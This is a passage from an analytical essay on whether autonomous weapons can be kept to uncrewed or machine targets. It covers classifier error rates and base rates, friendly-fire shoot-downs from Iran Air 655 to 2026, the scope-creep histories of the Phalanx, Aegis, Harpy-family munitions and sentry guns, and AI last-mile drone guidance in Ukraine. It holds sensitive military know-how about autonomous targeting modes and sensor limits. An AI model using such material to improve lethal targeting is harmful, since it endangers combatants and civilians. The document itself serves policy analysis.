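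Microphones can pick up motors and propellers at short range. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026) used recordings from combat and scored its software on how reliably it ranked recordings of drones above other recordings. The software scored 97.2 per cent for drones at near or medium distance and 93.8 per cent for distant ones. Wind and other noise make detection harder.

Cameras show a target's shape, while infrared cameras show its heat and depend less on daylight. Both struggle when the target is only a few pixels wide. Lasers can identify targets from further away. *Long-Distance Field Demonstration of Imaging-Free Drone Identification in Intracity Environments* (2025) describes a laser system that told apart three drone models from the same manufacturer at 5 kilometres. The system used the timing of the reflected light, without forming an image.

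Finally, military aircraft carry transponders for identification friend or foe (IFF). A radar station sends a coded query, and the transponder replies with a code that marks the aircraft as friendly. A correct reply is good evidence, but silence is ambiguous because enemies, some civilian aircraft and friendly aircraft with faulty equipment all fail to give the code. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* explained that a broken or accidentally switched-off transponder could be enough to cause a friendly-fire incident. Even a correct reply doesn't show whether the aircraft has a crew, since a friendly drone can carry a transponder too.

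Small drones pose little difficulty. Nobody can ride in a quadcopter half a metre across, so correctly recognising one is enough to establish that it is empty. An uncrewed-only rule is easiest to keep when it limits targets to machines too small to hold a person. For larger machines, the rule holds only if the weapon correctly recognises the particular model and that model never carries people.

### How often the software is wrong

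Much of the recent research is about birds, a common cause of false alarms. Tong and colleagues collected tracks with a military counter-drone radar that can follow small objects out to at least 2 kilometres. Their test set had 611 tracks, and the published rates imply that 40 were drones and 571 were birds. The software found 32 of the drones and mistook 18 birds for drones, so 18 of its 50 "drone" labels were wrong even though it misclassified only 3.15 per cent of the birds. Giving it ten points per track instead of five raised the share of drones it found from 80 to about 84 per cent but doubled the delay to 20 seconds.

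For *Improving visual differentiation of drones and birds in aerial surveillance* (2026), Luesutthiviboon, de Croon and colleagues filmed drones and birds with an infrared camera at two former Dutch air bases. The drones included quadcopters and fixed-wing models, at distances of up to about a kilometre. Software that used appearance alone classified 159 of 200 clips correctly, and adding the flight path raised this to 168 (a 16 per cent error rate). On an older, easier set of videos that contained only quadcopters, filmed within about 200 metres, the software using both appearance and flight path got 100 of 102 right (a 2 per cent error rate).

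*Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026) describes software that sorted photographs into 24 classes of bird and one of aircraft. It recognised all 20 aircraft in the test set, but about one in twenty of the images it labelled "aircraft" showed a bird. The test included no drones, and a photograph of an aircraft is easier to recognise than a distant speck.

None of these three studies measured how often software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, which is the error that matters most for an uncrewed-only rule. Researchers could measure it using the infrared and ordinary videos described in *LRDDv3* (2026), which show aeroplanes and helicopters as well as drones and birds. Armies may have their own figures but have reasons to keep them secret. Tong and colleagues could not even publish their radar's full specifications.

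Good results on one set of data may not carry over to another. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, lists an image detector that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one collection of drone videos and 0.50 on a collection that also contained birds. *SimD3* (2026) points out that only the drones in the second collection are labelled, so software trained on it gets no labelled examples of birds. A war would add unfamiliar drones, bad weather and enemies trying to deceive the sensors, so error rates in combat would probably be at least as high as the published ones.

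### Why the mix of aircraft matters

How far anyone can trust a label depends on the mix of aircraft as well as the classifier's error rate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of drones and wrongly labels 1 per cent of crewed aircraft as drones. The table shows the results for two different mixes of 1,000 aircraft.

| Aircraft flying past | Drones labelled "drone" | Crewed aircraft labelled "drone" | Share of "drone" labels that are wrong |
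|---|---|---|---|
| 990 drones and 10 crewed | 980.1 | 0.1 | About 1 in 9,800 |
| 10 drones and 990 crewed | 9.9 | 9.9 | Half |

The software is equally good in both rows. In general, if *D* drones and *C* crewed aircraft fly past, and the software labels a fraction *h* of the drones and a fraction *f* of the crewed aircraft as "drone", the share of "drone" labels that are wrong is *fC* / (*hD* + *fC*). When crewed aircraft are common, many of the "drone" labels are wrong even if *f* is small.

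Tong and colleagues' results show the same effect. Birds outnumbered drones by about 14 to 1 in their test, and 36 per cent of the "drone" labels were wrong. With equal numbers of birds and drones and the same error rates, about 4 per cent would have been wrong.

A test result is hard to use in a rule because the share of a weapon's targets that have pilots also depends on what is flying nearby. A government could require that a weapon mislabel no more than one crewed aircraft in a thousand, and a weapon near a busy airport could meet that standard even if most of its targets had pilots. The mix of aircraft can also change within minutes. A weapon might face a hundred attack drones and no friendly aircraft, and soon afterwards a line of friendly jets returning with one drone behind them. An operator could reasonably learn to trust the weapon's "uncrewed" labels during the raid, but those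 labels would be less reliable when the jets returned.

Engineers can lower *f* by making the software demand more evidence before it labels anything a drone, but then it misses more real drones. Someone has to choose how much evidence to require, and a commander under heavy attack, with people dying on the base, would want to require less, even though that raises *f*.

### When the type is right and the assumption is wrong

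Machines built to operate without a crew sometimes carry people. In June 2026 an American drone boat picked up two aviators whose Army helicopter had gone down during a patrol. The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026) reports that another helped to rescue a fighter pilot off the coast of Oman in December. A weapon that correctly identified either boat's type and attacked it as an uncrewed target could have killed the people just rescued. Ukrainian units have used ground robots to bring back wounded soldiers, which creates the same danger on land. The law of war protects wounded and shipwrecked people like these.

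Passenger drones are another example. The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, carries two passengers and no pilot. *AirGuard* (2026), a study of telling drones from birds by radar, counts an "Ehang eVTOL", an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, as a drone. That is reasonable for telling drones from birds, but if a target library used the same category, "drone" could include an aircraft with two people in it.

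Some aircraft that normally carry a crew can also fly without one. In April 2024 Ukraine attacked an industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from the front, with what appeared to be light aircraft converted to fly without a crew. In 2022 a Black Hawk helicopter flew over Kentucky with nobody aboard, but a crew could fly the same helicopter the next day. The two flights could look identical to a weapon's sensor.

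Under a strict uncrewed-only rule, an autonomous weapon could not fire at a type of light aircraft that people also fly without other proof that it was empty. An aircraft of that type converted to fly without a pilot would therefore get through unless a person took over. If the defenders widen the limit to include light aircraft, they can stop the attack, but they put ordinary pilots at risk.

Crewed aircraft that hunt drones pose a different problem. They fly in the same area as the drones, at the same time and sometimes along the same path, even if they don't look like them. Ukrainian crews have chased drones in the Yak-52, a two-seat propeller trainer. In two of the shoot-downs of American jets described below, the Super Hornet in 2024 and the F-15Es in March 2026, the crews had reportedly been looking for drones. A defence that identifies hostile aircraft by place and timing will tend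 to mistake the aircraft sent to help it for hostile ones.

These machines are still rare compared with small drones that cannot carry anyone. The assumption that a drone is empty is nearly always correct, but it will become less reliable as armies use robots to move people.

### Iran Air 655 and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes had Aegis, a combat system that detects and tracks aircraft automatically. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the system's recordings showed an airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards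 the ship, and he decided to fire.

The crew thought they were shooting at a fighter with people in it. A rule limiting attacks to materiel would have allowed that, because an F-14 is a machine. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to uncrewed targets would not have applied, because a person made the decision. The case is better evidence about people than about automation, because the automated system recorded the correct facts and people under stress misread them. Those who expect autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people can fairly cite it.

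The Patriot shoot-downs during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are much more directly relevant to the limit. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18. In both cases, the system had misclassified a crewed aircraft as an uncrewed target. It identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

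The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found three main weaknesses. The system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", and its operators were trained to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots encountered nine ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

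This case was similar to the second row of the table, but far more extreme. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, which would be an excellent error rate in a laboratory. But they did so while engaging nine enemy missiles. The board estimated that the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could be expected to kill someone.

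People also took part in both decisions. The crew had to approve the shot at the Tornado. According to The Register (2004), a British report blamed a "system error" linked to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The report also blamed inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them. In the F/A-18 case, Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the commander ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

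Training had made it harder for crews to notice such mistakes. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop missiles, and the board noted that the system had no assigned role against aircraft. This narrow list of intended targets did not protect the pilots, and it may have put them in more danger because the crews had less practice at recognising anything else.

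The board still called the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and none did any damage. A system that waited longer for proof would have risked letting one through. The board nevertheless recommended giving operators more control.

### Mistakes since 2024

American forces made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a crewed F/A-18 Super Hornet for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down as it was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The ship narrowly missed a second Super Hornet. Both jets had been refuelling aircraft or returning during a Houthi attack with drones and cruise missiles. The two crew of the first jet ejected and survived.

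TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The equipment that should have distinguished the jets from missiles had been failing for weeks, including the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF had failed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed. But the captain made the decision to fire, and the investigators judged it wrong given all the information available. They also blamed poor training and watch-keeping. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending.

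The ship's crew had a chance to stop firing. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer supervising the watch didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The aircrew had been looking for an attack drone, and at first they thought the ship's missile was aimed at it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which also affected other ships.

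Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, blamed Kuwaiti air defences in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports suggesting that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles while responding to drones. Central Command had not confirmed this. If the reports are right, a person in a cockpit chose the targets, although that pilot may have depended on radar labels or on controllers elsewhere. The F-15Es were also hunting drones, according to We Are The Mighty's *How Kuwait’s air defenses downed three American F-15 Strike Eagles*.

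On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 after Iranian drone and missile attacks around the Strait of Hormuz. The F-16's pilot was the one the drone boat helped to rescue. Investigators had not yet explained what the attacking crew saw or how much of the targeting was automatic, so it would be too early to blame either software or people. Two days later the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting".

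Mistakes can happen with very little automation. At the Borris training area in Denmark in September 2025, soldiers fired 43 shots at what they took to be a drone, after unexplained drone sightings had made people nervous. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports evidence from the broadcaster TV2 that the soldiers may have fired at a passenger plane. This evidence contradicts the military's account, and the matter remains in dispute.

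People have also made the opposite error and let a hostile aircraft through. In January 2024, a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It may have got through because the defenders mistook it for an American drone returning at the same time, according to preliminary reports cited in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024). The defenders would have been right that it was a drone with no one aboard, but they still needed to know whose it was. Cases like this push commanders to fire sooner, which makes them more likely to hit a friendly crew.

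In most of these cases a person decided to shoot, so they don't prove that an autonomous weapon would have done worse. But they show that a person is a weak safeguard if that person sees the same faulty label and has only seconds to question it. Someone outside the system can sometimes notice the error, as the Super Hornet crew did, but the warning has to reach someone able and willing to stop the weapon.

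Armies can also try to ensure that no one is aboard by controlling the airspace. If no crewed aircraft enter a zone, every aircraft that a weapon finds there is either uncrewed or an intruder, and the software's error rate matters much less for friendly crews. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft for a similar reason. Closing a zone does not protect a civilian pilot who strays into it, and the people who control the weapon must know which routes friendly aircraft are using. The Gettysburg shot down a jet on its approach to the Truman, even though the ship was in charge of air defence for the Truman's group.

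## Did earlier defensive weapons keep to their first targets?

Since the 1980s, navies and armies have given several well-known defensive weapons new targets, some with people aboard. But the number of targets that these weapons attack by themselves has grown much less. When the US Navy wanted the Phalanx to fire at speedboats as well as missiles, for example, it put an operator in charge of the shots at speedboats. Whether a weapon's history looks like scope creep therefore depends on whether one tracks its targets, the places where armies use it, or how much it does without a person.

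### The Phalanx at sea and on land

The Navy tested the Phalanx gun aboard USS Bigelow in 1977 and first installed it for service in 1980, on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that the gun's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within a range the crew can adjust. A piloted aircraft diving at the ship could pass these tests as easily as a missile, and the designers intended the gun to stop both, so the Phalanx was never limited to uncrewed targets.

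To deal with speedboats, which move far more slowly than missiles, the Navy bought a new version of the Phalanx gun, Block 1B, which had an infrared camera. It installed the first one on the frigate USS Underwood in 1999. A U.S. Navy fact file archived in 2004 lists the new targets as small fast boats, helicopters, "small terrorist aircraft" and surface mines. According to the file, the Phalanx engages missiles and aircraft automatically, but Block 1B has a "man-in-the-loop system" for the new threats. *Last line of defense*, a product page from the gun's manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators track and identify a target by eye before engaging it.

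The Phalanx had therefore gained more crewed targets, but it did less by itself against them than against missiles. The camera probably explains both changes. It let the gun follow a boat, but an operator had to look at the picture because software of the time would have struggled to tell an attacker from a fishing boat. Software that recognises boats reliably would weaken that reason for keeping an operator. When the U.S. Navy updated its fact file in 2021, it added drones to the list of targets and no longer mentioned a man in the loop. The Navy may just have shortened the text, since it still used "automatically" only for missiles and fast aircraft.

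The Phalanx gun moved to land quickly. In June 2004 commanders in Iraq urgently requested protection against rockets and mortars. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, records that the first land-based Phalanx reached a base in Iraq in May 2005. According to an Army handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this was five months after the first funding. Soldiers used "ad hoc" tactics worked out in demonstrations and in Iraq, and more than a year later the Army still had not made the system a permanent programme.

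The Phalanx gun's list of targets became shorter when it was adapted for use on land. SIPRI found that the land version could engage only incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistaken or stray shot is more likely to hurt someone on land than at sea. Rockets and mortar shells carry no people, so the land version comes closer to an uncrewed-only rule than the naval version ever has. Kenney (2012), in *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, reported for the Army that a human operator certified the target and that the gun's rounds exploded in the air to reduce injuries on the ground. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, one of these guns destroyed one of five rockets aimed at Kabul airport, according to Defense Daily.

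The speed of the change is less reassuring. Commanders under fire got a naval gun into a new role within a year, before anyone had written settled doctrine for it. They needed protection from shells, which is a fairly harmless use of an automatic gun. Commanders in another war might want a more harmful use just as urgently.

### Aegis and its automatic mode

The Navy first deployed the Aegis combat system in 1983, on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. The Vincennes carried Aegis when it shot down an airliner in 1988. A ship's crew decides in advance what Aegis may do automatically. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, explains that operators enter "doctrine statements", which specify automatic actions for any target that meets certain conditions. One statement might cover any object that is flying towards the ship above a given speed and has not identified itself as friendly. The limit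 on what Aegis attacks by itself is therefore partly a setting that the crew can tighten or loosen without changing the ship's missiles or radar.

Aegis has gained many uses. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes a system that defends against aircraft, ships, submarines and ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists a five-inch gun, anti-submarine rockets and Tomahawk cruise missiles among the weapons now connected to it. Tomahawks attack targets on land, so the Navy's defense against missiles is now also part of how it attacks other countries.

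The automatic mode seems to have stayed much narrower. SIPRI, relying on a 2005 conference paper, reported that the Navy reserved full automatic operation for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Watermolen describes a normal engagement as one in which operators choose the weapon and the computer works out when and where to fire. But the evidence for restraint is thin, because the conference paper is more than 20 years old and the Navy doesn't publish the doctrine statements its ships use today.

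Crews can also quickly take back control of both Aegis and the Patriot, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). But human control doesn't always prevent friendly fire. After a Patriot shot down a British jet in 2003, the Army kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic shots, yet another battery killed an American pilot less than two weeks later, according to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

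### From the Harpy to the Mini Harpy

Israel developed the Harpy after its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used decoy drones and radar-homing missiles very successfully against air defences. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), still advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and dedicated to attacking air defences. Its targets and autonomy have not changed in three decades of sales to foreign armies. Its seeker homes in on radar signals, so it could not find a lorry or a soldier.

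IAI removed that technical barrier with the Harop, a larger relative of the Harpy that carries a camera. According to FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, an operator can select targets while the weapon circles overhead. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises it for use against tanks, command posts, supply depots and uncrewed boats as well as air defences. A person supervises the attack and can call it off. As with the Phalanx, adding a camera widened the range of targets, which led to the addition of an operator.

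SIPRI reported that the Harop also had a fully autonomous mode, but that armies seemed to reserve it for attacks on air defences. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used Harops against six Armenian military targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers. Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept an operator in the loop, so the strike on the bus would not have broken a machine-target limit, which restricts only what a weapon selects by itself.

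IAI later combined the two designs in the Mini Harpy, which has both a radar seeker and a camera. When the company announced the weapon, Lappin described the camera guidance as "man-in-the-loop" in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. But in its brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI promises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". In the same brochure, IAI recommends a man in the loop to avoid collateral damage, and on another IAI page it offers fully autonomous operation "as an option".

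If the brochure is accurate, the Mini Harpy can attack a wide range of targets without a human operator, which neither the Harpy nor the Harop was known to do. This is the best evidence of scope creep in any of these histories. But the brochure doesn't explain how the weapon recognises "all types" of target, and the autonomous option may work only against radars. Drone Wars UK quotes evidence to a British parliamentary committee that arms companies "play up the sophistication and autonomy of their products" in marketing and play them down at the United Nations. The brochure also doesn't show that any customer has used the autonomous mode against anything except a radar.

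The places where these weapons can be used have also changed. Israel designed the Harpy to clear a path through enemy air defences. Its maker now also offers the Rotem, a small multi-rotor munition for what Mönch's *Operational Loitering Munition for Naval Applications* calls "urban and complex environments". Mistakes in such places are more likely to kill bystanders, whatever the target.

### Weapons that kept to a narrow job

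Active protection systems are the clearest case of weapons that kept to their first targets. They sit on a tank, detect incoming anti-tank rockets and missiles, and usually fire small rockets or a shotgun-like blast to stop them. Russia and Israel have both used them in combat. SIPRI counted 17 models in 2017, the oldest from 1978, all designed to stop incoming projectiles. Like the Phalanx, they recognise a threat by its speed and path.

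All 17 also carry out the whole attack by themselves, because no person could react in time. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system needing 300 milliseconds to respond can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile is fired from at least 400 metres away, while a system that responds in half a millisecond can stop one fired from within 10 metres. The role of these systems could hardly grow, since they handled the whole attack from the start. Their launchers, which fire a short-range blast at a rocket, also aren't much use for hunting other targets.

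Trophy, an Israeli system, also calculates where the shot came from, and the crew can use that information to fire back at the people who launched the rocket. Engineers would only need to connect it directly to the tank's machine gun, and a purely defensive sensor would then be used to target people. That would be a clear example of reuse, though SIPRI reported nothing of the kind.

The United States pioneered active protection but by 2017 had never fielded it, despite the technology's narrow list of targets. One concern was that explosive interceptors could injure civilians or friendly soldiers near the tank. Israel reportedly used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014 without causing any civilian casualties. The American concern still supports critics who think target type is the wrong test, because the danger came from where the weapon might explode.

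Weapons designed to attack crewed machines have also kept to their original targets. The CAPTOR mine remained an anti-submarine weapon throughout its service. In the early 1980s, the US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk, which flew towards where an operator expected an enemy ship to be and searched with radar if it found nothing there. According to CNAS, the Navy retired it without ever using it in combat, so its limit to ships went untested.

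Other weapons never entered service, so their use could not spread to new targets. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying munition designed to hunt missile launchers that moved and hid after firing. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the target was closer. It would attack anything that matched its target library. Tests went well, but CNAS reports that Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially in longer searches over larger areas. SIPRI adds that the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times, and that cost and technical problems also contributed. Germany and Britain cancelled similar projects.

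These cancellations are good evidence that armed forces sometimes give up autonomy when they don't trust it. But the officials who stopped LOCAAS were worried about mistakes and loss of control, not about an autonomous attack on a launcher with a crew. Britain fielded the Dual-Mode Brimstone, a missile that searches an assigned area for armoured vehicles and picks one to attack. It reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings by their radar image. An operator can guide it with a laser, but in its autonomous mode nobody can intervene after launch. So an autonomous weapon for attacking crewed vehicles was already in service by 2017, and nobody had to expand the purpose of a defensive weapon to get it.

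### Guns that could already find people

Companies built sentry guns to detect people from the start, so these weapons don't fit the idea that autonomous weapons begin with machine targets and later move on to people. SIPRI found three models: Samsung's SGR-A1, completed in 2006; Rafael's Sentry Tech, completed in 2007; and the Super aEgis II, completed in 2010 by the South Korean company DODAAM. They resemble small versions of the Phalanx, but they detect body heat and human movement. The Super aEgis II can supposedly lock on to a person 3 kilometres away in daylight. None can tell a soldier from a civilian, although the SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

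The SGR-A1 and Sentry Tech reportedly only alert an operator, who talks to the person through a loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to do everything by itself, including giving the warning. Prospective customers feared it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, all its customers used that mode.

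DODAAM's gun could find a person and fire without an operator, and no treaty stopped buyers from using it that way, but they asked for an operator anyway. Sceptics would expect restraint to fail in such a case. However, DODAAM has an obvious interest in describing its customers as careful, and the fully autonomous mode was still available, so buyers could have switched to it later without replacing the gun.

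The South Korean guns did spread geographically. South Korea developed them with its border with North Korea in mind, but the 1953 armistice forbids such weapons in the demilitarised zone between the two countries. SIPRI concluded that the army had never placed them inside the zone, although the newspaper Stars and Stripes reported in a 2010 headline that they were deployed there. South Korea tried out the SGR-A1 in Iraq and Afghanistan and later retired it. DODAAM reportedly sold the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other important sites. Israel used Sentry Tech along the border with Gaza, as originally intended.

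Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a sight called SMASH for ordinary rifles. The soldier marks a target and squeezes the trigger, and the sight delays the shot until it is likely to hit. The British Army bought SMASH in 2023 for use against small drones, but the company also sells it for use against ground targets, including people. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely controlled turret from the same company at a checkpoint in Hebron to fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at crowds.

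A soldier who marks each target with SMASH is using a semi-autonomous weapon, which no version of the machine-target limit restricts. A motorised turret could come under the limit if it searched for drones and fired by itself. The American company Allen Control Systems makes a turret called Bullfrog that aims a standard machine gun at drones. Armies have used machine guns against people for more than a century, so only the software, the sensors and the rules for using them would need to change for a turret like Bullfrog to guard a path against infantry. Nobody would choose a Phalanx for that job, because it weighs about six tonnes and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The Phalanx's long record is therefore a weak guide to how armies will use these turrets.

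### Comparing the cases

The table lists the changes for each weapon and compares the result with the four ways a limit can fail: widening, reuse, repeal and misidentification.

| Weapon | Targets | Place of use | What it does without a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx at sea | Missiles and aircraft, later also boats, helicopters and drones | Ships throughout | Whole attack on missiles and fast aircraft | More targets, but an operator for the boats |
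| Phalanx on land | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds | Army bases instead of ships | Finds and tracks; an operator certifies the target | Reuse, against uncrewed targets only |
| Aegis | Mainly air attack at first, later also ballistic missiles | Mostly ships | Full automatic mode reportedly only for anti-ship cruise missiles | No known widening of the automatic mode |
| Patriot | Aircraft at first, later mainly missiles | Land throughout | Can carry out the whole attack | Misidentification in 2003 |
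| Harpy | Radars throughout | Enemy air defences | Whole attack | No failure |
| Harop | Air defences, tanks, depots and a bus | Wider battlefield | Whole attack reportedly only on air defences | Reuse of the Harpy concept, with an operator |
| Mini Harpy | "All types", according to its maker | Wider battlefield | Whole attack, as an option | Possible widening, unconfirmed in use |
| Active protection | Rockets and missiles throughout | Tanks, and some uncrewed vehicles | Whole attack | No failure |
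| CAPTOR | Submarines throughout | Deep water | Whole attack | No failure |
| Sentry guns | People from the start | Borders, later also air bases | Finds and tracks; an operator reportedly fires | Never within the limit, but buyers asked for less autonomy |
| SMASH sight | Drones and people | Wherever infantry fight | Times the shot | Outside the limit, because a soldier selects |

The list of targets grew in several cases, but only the Mini Harpy may have combined a wider list with full autonomy. The Phalanx at sea and the Harop look like clear examples of scope creep if we count all their targets, but stable if we count only autonomous attacks. Only the second count tests the machine-target limit, because the limit was never meant to govern what operators attack.

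Armed forces did not repeal a limit on targets in any of these cases, mostly because there was seldom one to repeal. The American directive dates from 2012, long after the Navy added boats to the Phalanx's targets and sent the gun to Iraq. These histories show what armed forces did when they had few constraints. A formal limit might have made them more careful, or they might have just added to the list of permitted targets.

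### The bias in choosing cases

Histories of scope creep tend to feature weapons that spread, such as a gun that moved from ships to desert bases, because they make better stories than weapons that didn't, such as a tank's active protection system that has stopped only rockets since it entered service. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which campaigns on autonomous weapons, observes that systems such as the Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer ones. People have therefore had less reason to investigate them, and weapons that kept to their first targets are probably more common than the debate suggests.

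There are many defensive weapons that nobody has followed closely. By February 2007 about 900 Phalanx guns had gone to 22 navies, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons. SIPRI found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries. CNAS (2015) counted only countries whose defences had an autonomous mode under human supervision, and found at least 30. We can't tell from a few famous systems how all these countries set up their weapons, and an unusual setting on one ship might never become public.

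Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. SIPRI had too little information to compare different armed forces' rules for using air defences. Governments have a reason to publicise the role of human operators and keep quiet about automatic modes, so some of the weapons listed as "no failure" may have failed without outsiders knowing. The results for the Harop and the Super aEgis II also rest on reports of what users or manufacturers did or said.

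A survey of weapons in service would also miss cancelled ones such as LOCAAS, which is one of the better examples of restraint. To avoid choosing cases by their outcome, a researcher could take every weapon that had an autonomous mode on a certain date and check years later what had become of each. The starting list could be SIPRI's from 2017 or the 24 weapons in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023). The researcher would need to record the mode in which armies used each weapon as well as its targets, or every new target would be counted as creep.

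Even a perfect sample of old weapons might be a poor guide to new ones. The oldest automatic air defence system still in use in 2017 was the Soviet S-75, introduced in 1957, and SIPRI found that the basic technology had changed little since the Second World War. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that autonomous targeting began mainly with objects at sea and in the air, where the surroundings are simpler. Landmines were an exception and have always killed people without an operator's decision. Most other weapons were first aimed at targets that simple sensors could find.

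Modern software removes much of that restriction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argued in April 2026 that systems such as Aegis and the Patriot follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas machine learning can also find hidden vehicles and people on the ground. The Harpy has attacked only radars for 30 years, but this is weak evidence of restraint because it could never have attacked anything else. The sentry guns are better evidence because they could find people, and their buyers reportedly still wanted an operator to fire. But there were only three models, and those buyers were guarding fixed sites, where an operator could control the gun by cable without enemy jamming.

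## What has the war in Ukraine done to the limit?

An operator can control a sentry gun through a cable, but most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on radio. The pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera, and both armies jam the signal. If the picture disappears a few hundred metres from a tank, the drone will probably miss unless it can finish the attack by itself.

Pilots are also scarce and in danger. Russia reportedly formed a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and later its defence minister, told the outlet that operators should be able to fly a drone from any Ukrainian city, and that autonomy would come next. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports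 that Ukraine is also running out of soldiers. A pilot normally flies one small drone at a time, whereas a crew can launch several autonomous drones and leave. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said the technology is "about our survival" in Associated Press' *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

An army can get round jamming without letting software choose the target. Both sides control some drones through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, which nobody can jam, although the fibre limits their range. Russia has also begun using its long-range Gerbera drones to control smaller attack drones, according to Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026). Both methods keep a person in control, but neither reduces the number of pilots needed.

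### Last-mile guidance and self-selection

The most common use of AI in these drones is last-mile guidance, also called pixel-lock. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen and then marks it. Software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers towards it, so the drone can carry on if it loses its link to the pilot. In Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, Fedorov named this technique among his favourite uses of AI. One Ukrainian company's low-cost version runs on ordinary cameras and computers. These drones are semi-autonomous because the pilot has selected the target, so no version of the machine-target limit covers them.

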